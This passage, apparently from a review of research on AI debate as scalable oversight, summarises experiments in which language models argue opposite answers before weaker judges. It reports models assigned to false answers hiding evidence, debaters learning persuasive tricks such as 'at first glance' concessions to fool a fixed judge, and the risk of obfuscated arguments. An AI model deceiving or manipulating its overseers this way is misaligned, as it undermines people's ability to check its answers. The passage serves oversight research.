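The ten-point gap between the two human conditions is significant at p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. With GPT-4, debate and consultancy didn't differ significantly.

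Human consultants who argued alone for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant hid a key piece of evidence and the judge failed to extract it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence. Debates revealed less of the story than consultancies did, 3.5% compared with 5.8%, so the debate judges were not just reading more. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to make the same inference when a debater raised no objection to Bali.

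GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of those where it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to spot. An opponent therefore had little deception to correct. GPT-4 was also a poor debater: it quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

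Every condition looks worse in the last column of the table, which gives the judges' average score. Judges reported a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who says "50%" and stops at once scores −1, and only the human debates had a better average than that. Judges were right far more than half the time in all four conditions, but this rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, a judge who gives the correct answer a 5% chance scores −4.3.

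These results support prediction 1, that the honest side is favoured, but only on average. With skilled people on both sides, the side with the correct answer won 84% of debates, which doesn't show that it is favoured on each question. The comparison is also imperfect because the debates began in February 2023, the consultancies in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, while the group of participants kept changing. Michael and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. If so, the judges did well partly because the liars played badly. The honest side also played imperfectly. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, it had missed evidence it could have used, and at least one debater with the correct answer decided that lying would help.

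### More persuasive models

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found that model debaters clearly helped judges. They used GPT-4-Turbo on hard QuALITY questions, again with the story hidden from the judge. The debaters used best-of-16 sampling, in which a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive of 16 versions. The researchers told judges to trust only quotations that software had verified. Debates lasted three rounds. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit, so neither gave the judge more to read.

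| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The 21 human judges each answered 47 questions, spread over the different conditions. Without using the answer key, Khan and colleagues chose them from a group of 30 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Asking questions didn't make debate judges more accurate. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between that judge and a judge with no help.

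People judging GPT-4 consultancies were about equally accurate in the two studies, at 80% for Michael and colleagues and 78% for Khan and colleagues. With GPT-4 debates, accuracy was 78% for Michael and colleagues and 88% for Khan and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the judges, the prompts and the version of GPT-4 all differ, but it fits the view that the earlier GPT-4 debaters failed because they argued badly. Khan and colleagues' debaters could still have argued better. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the honest debater made a weak case, usually with badly chosen quotations.

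Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four language models by varying how many samples each could choose from and whether it could revise its drafts. They gave the debaters Elo ratings based on a tournament, and then had each one debate a copy of itself. In the study's best-known result, the judge was right more often in these debates when the debater had a higher rating. With consultants, the judge was less accurate when they were better at winning the judge over, because choosing among samples helped consultants defending false answers more than it helped those defending correct ones.

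This tests prediction 4, that verdicts stay correct as both debaters get stronger. The test covers only the range of strength that prompting and sampling could reach in early 2024, and Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence about optimal play. Their accuracy figures also support prediction 1 on average, though the earlier reservation about individual questions still applies.

### How much of this is retrieval?

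Khan and colleagues then tested which part of the debate helped the judge. They compared debaters who could only quote the story, only argue, or do both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people in 2022, when quotations helped but adding arguments to them didn't.

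Much of the judge's gain in the hidden-text setting comes from seeing the right passages. The opponent still matters, because the model judge is right only 54% of the time with a consultant, who can also quote the text. A consultant defending a false answer quotes whatever supports it, while in a debate the other side can supply the passage that was left out. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Other subjects would need other evidence that a judge can trust, such as a simulator or experimental data.

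The 84% and 88% figures may therefore not carry over to problems with no hidden text. When Khan and colleagues ran smaller tests on such problems, debate did no better than letting the model answer alone. The judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters, so it had no disadvantage that debate could make up for.

### Better than consultancy, better than the judge alone

Debate can beat consultancy and still leave a judge less accurate than with no help. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly alone. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time talks the judge out of some right answers, and accuracy falls to 65%. When an opponent argues the other side, accuracy is 75%. Debate is then ten points better than consultancy but five points worse than no help.

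Comparing debate with consultancy measures what the opponent adds when the judge is already hearing from a model that may be lying. Comparing debate with the judge alone shows whether the whole procedure is worth running. For training, the second comparison is the more demanding test, because debate has to produce a better reward than the judge's own opinion of each answer, which a developer can use without running a debate.

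In the hidden-text setting, the difference hardly shows. A judge who can't read the story is close to guessing, so almost any information from the story will help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, even judges given only consultancy did better than judges with no help. The baseline is still worth measuring, because a model judge's training data might have included the stories. A score of 48% without help is good evidence that the judge couldn't recall the answers. More generally, Carro and colleagues point out that one has to know what judges believed before a debate to credit the debate with their answers. Michael and colleagues asked judges this, and in 91% of their debates the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%.

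Where everyone sees the same material, the judge alone may already do well. Debate can then make the judge worse.

### Nine tasks, most of them with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in 2024, with nine tasks of 128 questions each. Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models served as judges: Gemma 7B (by far the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

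| Tasks | Against consultancy | Against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: QuALITY, BoolQ (questions on short articles), GPQA (very hard science) with an article that explains the answer | Debate better | Debate better, except with Gemma 7B, where it made no difference |
| Nothing hidden: GPQA without the article, MMLU (college subjects), GSM8K (mathematics), PrOntoQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Debate better | Better with GPT-3.5, no significant difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
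| Images: MMMU (college questions with pictures) | Debate better | No significant difference; Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge |

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in every experiment. They also did better with debate than alone, but that gain mostly disappeared when they could see what the debaters saw. Even in the hidden-text tasks, judges who read the article did better than judges who heard a debate about it.

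The four judges' results on the tasks with nothing hidden aren't equally informative. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to make use of a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as able as the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were moderately weaker than the debaters, which is the case debate is meant for. GPT-3.5 gained a little (p = 0.037), and for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference could be chance (p = 0.1).

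Kenton and colleagues offer an explanation more favorable to debate. They suggest that developers train and select language models to answer questions directly, and that reading a debate critically is an unfamiliar task for them. If so, the judge is the weak point, and training it or using people instead could change the result. Consistent with this, Carro and colleagues later found that debate leads human judges, but not weaker AI judges, to correct themselves. People also outscored models as judges under every protocol in Khan and colleagues' study. But asking the model judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made things worse in 2024 experiments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that works through a question alone gives less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

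They also repeated the test of debater strength, using five debaters, one-turn debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on the hidden-text tasks, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found. On the tasks without hidden text, the debaters differed little in strength and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Choosing the best of four samples raised a debater's Elo rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy.

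The results mildly favour prediction 1, because every debater had an advantage when it held the correct answer. They support prediction 4 less strongly than the QuALITY results do, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that the steep trend found on QuALITY holds for other tasks. The comparison with consultancy supports the idea that an opponent protects the judge from a liar, but it doesn't show that the judge needed to hear from the liar at all.

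### When the model chooses its answer

A consultant who lies half the time is an artificial baseline for debate, since a real model will usually give the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also compared open debate, in which one side defends the model's own answer, with open consultancy, in which a lone consultant does. For this comparison, they used the existing assigned-side transcripts in which the model happened to be defending its own answer.

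That answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of those with nothing hidden, and 71% of those with images. A judge could therefore do well on the hidden-text tasks by always believing the open consultant. Debate lost its advantage in overall accuracy. On the hidden-text tasks, judges did better with open consultancy than with open debate. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

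The results differ depending on whether the model had chosen the correct answer. When it had chosen a wrong one, judges usually accepted it from an open consultant but caught far more of the errors in open debate. When it had chosen correctly, the opponent in debate made judges somewhat less accurate by casting doubt on a true answer. Which protocol is better depends on which mistake matters more. Kenton and colleagues prefer open debate, although judges aren't more accurate with it overall, because a judge who accepted the model's errors during training would reinforce them.

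This experiment bears on prediction 1 again. It doesn't test prediction 2, because the models hadn't chosen their answers in order to win.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

By 2026, researchers were testing the same question with much stronger models, and the results were again mixed. In February of that year, Elasky and Nakasako of Palaestra Research reported mostly negative results from coding and reasoning tasks with no hidden information, using a strong debater and a weak judge. Participants chose which position to argue. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well when they saw only the debaters' answers, without the arguments. The problem arose when both participants were wrong, because judges tended to endorse an argument that sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so.

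Later in the year, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported a version of debate that sometimes worked. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for that view. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution with no critic present, so no model has to argue for something it thinks is false. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

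| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gains are in macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 score for correct solutions with its F1 score for incorrect ones. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of solutions the judge calls correct that are correct with the share of all correct solutions that the judge finds. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges inclined to agree, and a judge who always says "correct" would score well on plain accuracy whenever most solutions are correct.

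The measure, macro-F1, is itself biased in debate's favour. Suppose that half the solutions are correct and a judge guesses at random. The judge is right half the time whether it accepts 50% or 90% of the solutions, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 in the first case and about 0.40 in the second. Some of the gain over consultancy could therefore come from judges accepting fewer solutions without getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. The error rates suggest that this is not the full explanation. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while the share of correct ones they rejected was about the same.

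### What separated success from failure

Critics helped the judge in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic classified solutions more accurately than the judge did from the solution alone. In the other two, the critic was only about as accurate as the judge, so it didn't help. Being better at checking answers than at producing them wasn't enough to make a model a useful critic, since this was true of all five debater models.

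The judge also had to check what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a plainer account of the same work, gives an example from a programming problem about trees, which are networks that branch out from a root. The program had to build a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other node is attached directly to the root, but the proposer's program only rejected totals below *n*. With no critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, got the right results, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program fails. With three nodes the total must be at least 5, but the program would not reject a total of 3. The judge recalculated the minimum, traced the case and rejected the program.

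A judge can wrongly dismiss an equally good objection. In another problem, the critic correctly said that the program failed when *n* was 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge drew up a table of checks, but its row for 0 relied on a special rule that wasn't in the program, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of transcripts and found that this judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When a critic was present, it usually just summarised what the critic had said. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic.

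In those three pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. This implies that debate also improved on the judge working from the solution alone, an improvement that Kenton and colleagues had mostly failed to find. It also means that asking the critic directly, without a judge, would have worked about as well. A separate judge is useful only if the critic may be dishonest, and nobody had trained these critics to win. The experiment supports predictions 1 and 3 for a critic that is more or less honest.

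Five pairings are also a small sample for inferring a general rule. The two failures had both weak critics and inattentive judges, so we can't tell whether either problem alone would have caused failure. Differences in the judges' general ability might also explain the results, since the judge in the successful code pairing was the best programmer of the three code judges. The size of the gain also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original instructions encouraged the Qwen judge to be sceptical, which led it to reject many correct solutions in consultancy. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, the figure Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable.

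They ran into a different obstacle with mathematics problems. Models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems too recent to have been in their training data. A critic could therefore expose a bad step even when the answer was right. In the theorists' protocols, the steps of an argument are supposed to support its conclusion, so a false step counts against the answer. If a model gets its answers some other way and writes the steps for show, the judge learns little about the answer from who wins an argument about a step. Elasky and colleagues propose grading the reasoning instead, one item at a time.

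### Does anyone need the second round?

Of the benefits the theory predicts, the benefit of rebuttal has been the hardest to find in these experiments. Khan and colleagues varied the length of their debates from one round to six. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 got significantly worse after that, while GPT-4-Turbo held steady. Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three and found no significant difference. It also didn't matter in their debates whether the second speaker could see the first speaker's latest argument before replying. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening message, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases in the three successful pairings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, even with trained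 debaters.

These results count against different parts of debate. In a one-round debate of the kind Khan and Kenton ran, the two sides speak at the same time and neither replies to the other. If three rounds are no better, then rebuttal has added nothing. But a critic's opening message is already a reply to the proposer's solution, so Elasky and colleagues found only the answer to the objection and everything after it unnecessary. In the terms of the complexity theorems, one argument and one reply were enough, and the later alternations had no measurable effect.

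The tasks may explain that. A judge can immediately check a quotation or a failing input, which leaves nothing to argue about. Long debates should help when the first objection is itself too hard to judge, and few of these questions seem to have been like that. The format may matter too. The debaters in these experiments wrote free-form prose and the judge had to weigh the entire transcript, whereas the prime-counting debate narrows the dispute to a single number. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study free-form debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

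Prompted models may also be bad at replying to their opponents. Human judges in Michael and colleagues' study rated GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments, and rated human debaters at only 2.5. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after the opening round, before either side could answer the other. This is the best sign in any of these studies that later rounds can matter. Kenton and colleagues thought that models might learn to use the extra rounds if trained to debate.

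## Does training debaters to win make judges more accurate?

By the end of 2024, two groups had trained language models to win debates and then checked whether the judge was right more often. Radhakrishnan ran the first experiment at Anthropic in 2023, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael followed in 2024 with *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Both studies assigned the debaters their sides and used QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Judge accuracy rose in both, but in the first experiment the judge was being trained too.

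### A judge that learns along with the debaters

Radhakrishnan started from versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. One copy wrote an argument for each of the two answers, and another copy, the judge, read them and chose an answer. Each side wrote only one argument and never saw the other's, though it could try to rebut objections it expected. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

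The reward came from the judge's raw scores for the two answers, called logits, which a standard formula converts into probabilities:

reward for A = judge's score for A − judge's score for B

Debater A's reward was the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gave to A, and B's was the same number with the opposite sign, so the game was zero-sum. The formula didn't include which answer was correct. If the judge was 75% sure of A, the rewards were 1.1 for A and −1.1 for B. At 99% they were 4.6 and −4.6, so a debater gained a lot by making an already convinced judge more certain.

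Radhakrishnan used 1,586 questions for training and kept 500 for testing. The debaters learned to win more often. Describing the project in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman put the improvement at about 100 Elo points, or a win rate of about 64% against an unoptimised debater.

In the first runs, the judge stayed fixed, and debaters defending the wrong answer learned to open by conceding that the right one looked correct at first glance, then say that a closer reading favoured their own. This was very effective at persuading the judge. The problem went away when Radhakrishnan began training the judge in parallel, by showing it the correct answer after each pair of arguments.

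For comparison, a second judge trained on the same questions and correct answers without seeing any debate.

| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Judge who sees no debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge without a debate did better than 50%, presumably because the wording of the questions and answers hints at which answer is correct. But training didn't improve its accuracy on the test questions, so the judge that saw debates hadn't improved just by learning what correct answers to QuALITY questions tend to look like. Its lead over the judge without a debate grew from 5.9 points to 10.7.

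This gain came from training the judge. Each figure in the middle column is an average over debaters of every strength, from untrained to fully trained, so only the judge changes from row to row. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between accuracy and the debaters' Elo ratings, and thought the likely reason was the limited ability of the models at the time. A mismatch between the debaters had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell sharply when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer, though less so with the most trained judge.

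### Why an answer key is extra help

The theorems about the game that Irving and colleagues proposed assume that the judge decides the last, simple step correctly, but not that anyone can look up the answer to the original question. Kenton and colleagues withheld the correct answers from training in their 2026 experiment because, as they point out, if those answers were available, developers would use them directly as the reward.

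A debater can keep using any trick that works on a fixed judge. But if the judge is trained on labels that give the correct answers, each time a trick wins for a false answer, the judge also learns to resist it. In the theory, the opponent is supposed to expose tricks. Radhakrishnan's debaters couldn't do this because they never saw each other's arguments, so the judge had to learn to resist tricks from the labels instead.

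The judge may also have learned to recognise these debaters' habits. If a debater writes "at first glance" only when it is defending a wrong answer, a judge with access to the answers can learn that the phrase signals a falsehood. It would then become more accurate without getting better at weighing evidence. Comparison with the judge who saw no debate doesn't rule this out, because that judge had no arguments to learn from.

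Bowman's plan was to train judges extensively on questions with known answers and then use them on harder ones. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called it "a big open question" whether the judges' skill would transfer. Radhakrishnan's experiment could not test this transfer, because the training and test questions both came from QuALITY. Bowman also worried that people might have blind spots that no amount of correction would remove.

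### A judge trained on people's verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge without using the correct answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They trained it to reproduce the human judges' verdicts and stated confidence, even though about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. They didn't update the judge after that, and its training data included no transcripts from the new debaters. Training on human verdicts is closer to how a developer would have to use debate, since people can give verdicts on questions whose answers nobody knows. But verdicts that are 90% correct are very good training data, and people might not be as accurate on harder questions.

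As a judge, the standard GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked to state a probability and tended to agree with whoever was speaking. It sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they defended the correct answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues had found that judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but Michael noted that the AI judge in that study sided with consultants about 90% of the time. Consultancy might have done badly there because the judge agreed so readily. The fine-tuned judge is therefore a fairer test of consultancy.

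Arnesen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B for the debaters. They expected this small open model to need some preparation, so they first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and by Khan and colleagues' strongest GPT-4-Turbo debaters, and then trained it to win.

### Branching debates

These debates had two turns. Each side wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. Arnesen and colleagues had the model play both sides and branched the debate at each turn to find out which speeches helped a debater win.

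1. One side is the target. It writes two versions of its opening, and the opponent writes one.
2. This makes two versions of the debate. In each, the target writes two versions of its second speech and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four resulting transcripts and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. A second speech is scored by the judge's confidence in the one transcript that contains it. An opening gets the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

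Suppose the first opening leads to transcripts where the judge is 80% and 60% confident, and the second opening to 55% and 45%. The openings then score 0.70 and 0.50. Each branched debate gives three pairs of speeches to compare, one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. Each side was the target once for each of the 1,252 questions, which made 7,512 pairs per round of training.

The training method was a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Standard DPO takes two outputs, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. It ignores how *much* better the output is. Arnesen and colleagues had the judge's exact confidence, so they used it to set a target:

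P = σ(γ × (r₀ − r₁))

P_θ = σ(β × [log(π_θ(y₀) / π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁) / π_ref(y₁))])

loss = H(P, P_θ) + α × (imitation loss on the better speech)

y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, and r₀ and r₁ are their scores. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and P measures how strongly the scores favour y₀ over y₁. π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained would write speech y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model would. P_θ measures how far training has shifted the model towards y₀ and away from y₁. The cross-entropy H is smallest when P_θ equals P. The last term, with a weight α of only 0.005, encourages the model to imitate the better speech.

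For debate, γ was 7 and β was 0.5. In the example, the openings' scores differ by 0.20, so P is about 0.80. Leaving aside the small last term, the model reaches this target when the ratio of the better opening's probability to the worse one's is about 16 times its starting value. If the scores differed by only 0.02, P would be 0.53 and the ratio would need to rise by only about a third. Standard DPO would set a target of 1 in both cases, so it would keep raising the ratio even when one speech was barely better.

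The team also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's odds, as Radhakrishnan had in effect done. A model trained this way beat one trained with standard DPO but won only 42% of its debates against the model trained on plain confidence. They ran two rounds of training, and for the second they went back to the model that had only imitated speeches and trained it on the pairs from both rounds.

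### A gain of four points

Training made the model much better at winning. The imitation-only model won 31% of its debates against versions saved at other points in training, while the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the imitation-only model.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested each version in debates against itself, using 433 questions from QuALITY's hard subset. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model than with the imitation-only one (p < 10⁻⁶). With a single debate per question, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about two points, too large for a 4-point difference to produce such a low p-value, so the test presumably included debates from many versions of the model.

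Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answer 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but it did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the saved versions, the researchers found no relation between a consultant's skill and the judge's accuracy that they could distinguish from noise.

The gain from debate appeared on both easy and hard questions. The researchers asked the imitation-only model which answer it would rather defend. They called a question easy if the model picked the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and hard if it didn't. In debates, the judge was right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones, and accuracy rose with debater strength in both groups. So even where the model had picked the false answer, the side assigned the true one won about two thirds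 of the debates. This modestly supports prediction 1, that the honest side is favoured, though only on average.

Training also changed the speeches. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-only model. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training, which may partly explain why stronger debaters didn't make the judge more accurate there.

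The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates under the fine-tuned judge and under an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned more of what appealed to one particular judge.

### Taking debate apart

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for both answers, can compare the two cases directly, and can read each side's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues introduced two new forms of consultancy to find out which of these differences matters.

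| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without seeing the other side's | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with second speeches that can reply to the openings | 77% |

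The figures are averages over all the saved versions. All three forms of consultancy used the same models, which had trained in single consultancy.

Ensembling helps because it can correct a judge who believes people too easily. Suppose the judge gives the consultant for answer A an 80% chance of being right, and later gives the consultant for answer B a 60% chance. The second verdict implies a 40% chance for A, so A averages 60% and wins even though the judge believed both consultants. Averaging the two verdicts adds four points, and having the judge read both cases together adds three more. Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore appear without either side replying to the other.

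The last two points could come from the debaters' replies or from their training against an opponent. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained new models for one-turn debates, in which neither side saw the other's speech. Judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-turn debates.

A one-turn debate looks exactly like a one-turn double consultancy to the judge, but the models were trained differently. A debater's reward depended on how its speech compared with an opposing speech in the same transcript, while a consultant only had to convince a judge who read nothing else. Judges were equally accurate with the two kinds of model at the start. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant except against the final version of the consultant.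 Training against an opponent thus seems to help the judge even when the opponents can't answer each other.

### What happened to rebuttal?

This experiment doesn't support prediction 3, that rebuttal helps the judge. In a one-turn debate the debaters can't answer each other, yet the judge was just as accurate as in debates with rebuttal, and accuracy still rose as the debaters got stronger.

Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the debaters were failing to refute each other or the judge was failing to use their refutations. One of their published debates, about why a family in a story is travelling together, shows what a weak reply looks like. One debater says the family are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and the other says they want to make money. Each opening quotes a member of the family. In the second turn, each debater says the other's argument is "based on a misinterpretation"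 of the character's words, then returns to its own case. A judge who can't read the story learns very little from two matching accusations. A more useful reply would quote the lines around the disputed passage to show what the character meant.

Arnesen and colleagues attribute debate's advantage to three things: the judge hears a case for both answers, the judge can compare them side by side, and an opponent discourages bad habits during training. A repetitive or unsupported speech may persuade a judge who reads nothing else, but it looks worse next to a speech full of evidence, so it earns less reward. Such tactics can work equally well for true and false answers, in which case learning them makes a model more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. This explanation fits the changes in quotation, although the experiment didn't directly test whether those changes caused the gain.

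On this explanation, the opponent still matters because it competes for the judge's confidence, whereas Irving and colleagues expected it to help by finding the flaws in a lie. In the hidden-text setting, a debater can win by supplying better quotations. On harder problems, a false argument may contain a subtle mistake in reasoning, and the opponent may have to point it out rather than just argue better for the other answer. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments, though their small debaters showed no sign of doing so.

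Rebuttal did somewhat better in experiments from 2026, at least where nothing was hidden from the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating many speeches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and favouring those that did best with a weaker judge. Adding a critic generally made the solutions selected by this process more accurate. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. Accuracy was almost no higher with the most successful critiques and replies than with ordinary prompted ones. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and the group doesn't rule out a benefit from better critics on harder problems or with more optimisation.

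Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds made no difference with prompted models, but they likewise left open whether rebuttals are useful during training. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, an extra rebuttal helped only when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. One would expect this from the complexity argument, since a judge who can work out the answer alone has little use for a reply.

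## Is judge accuracy that rises with debater strength evidence for the theory?

Khan and colleagues, using prompted models, and Arnesen and colleagues, using trained ones, found that a judge makes fewer mistakes when the debaters are better at winning. This is consistent with prediction 4, that verdicts stay right as both debaters get stronger. But no theorem implies a steady rise in accuracy, and a rise could also have causes that have little to do with the theory.

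### Why a rising trend looks like good news

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* treats a rise in judge accuracy with debater strength as evidence that a method will keep producing truth-seeking behaviour in more advanced systems. Michael, one of its authors, also argued this in the 2024 talk. He said the judge got better at finding the truth as the debaters got better at winning, and called this evidence that "if we keep optimizing the stronger AI, we'll be in good shape."

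The argument has some force because nobody rewarded these debaters for being right. A tactic that works equally well for true and false answers doesn't change judge accuracy, and one that works better for false answers lowers it. So if accuracy rises, whatever the stronger debaters do differently must, on average, help the correct side more.

Khan and colleagues found that every model had a higher rating when it defended the correct answer than when it defended the false one, and that the gap was wider for stronger debaters. They calculated the ratings on one set of questions and judge accuracy on another, and other judges gave similar results, so the trend is unlikely to be due to particular questions or a single judge.

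If judge accuracy reliably rises with debaters' win rates, that relationship would also be useful in practice. A developer can calculate win rates without knowing any correct answers, so they could train models to win and expect better verdicts, even on questions that nobody can check.

The comparison with consultancy, in which a model argues without an opponent, seems to complete the case. Arnesen and colleagues found no upward trend in judge accuracy when they trained consultants to persuade the same judge, and Michael told the audience that only debate showed a significant trend. If training models to persuade helps the judge only when they face an opponent, the improvement must depend partly on the opponent.

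### An upward trend with no opponent

That last step is the weakest, because judge accuracy can trend upward with one-sided methods too. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants to give one speech instead of two, the judge did become more accurate as the consultants improved, though the rise could easily be chance (p > 0.15).

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found a one-sided trend as well. They begin by questioning judge accuracy as a measure. A judge who believed whatever answer a model chose to give would be very accurate on their sample of school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. The judge would also get more accurate with every better model, without supervising anything.

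Assigned-side debate avoids this problem, since one debater always defends the false answer. To compare debate fairly with other methods, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the incentive to be honest, which is how much more the judge believes an agent when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. They tested five agents on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The agents were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3.

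| What the judge hears | Extra belief earned by arguing for the truth | Does it grow with the agent's skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 points | Not applicable |
| One argument | 61 points | Yes |
| One agent, whom the judge can question | 14–18 points | No significant trend |
| A debate | 68–71 points | Yes |

The points are percentage points of probability, converted from the paper's scoring rule. Debate gives the largest incentive. But the single argument also trends upward, although it has no opponent and gives no better incentive than the judge's own opinion. An upward trend can therefore occur without the mechanism that debate relies on, and without any benefit over a judge working alone. The trends are tentative because there are only five agents, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a trend does not formally guarantee anything about superhuman systems.

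### 77% of what?

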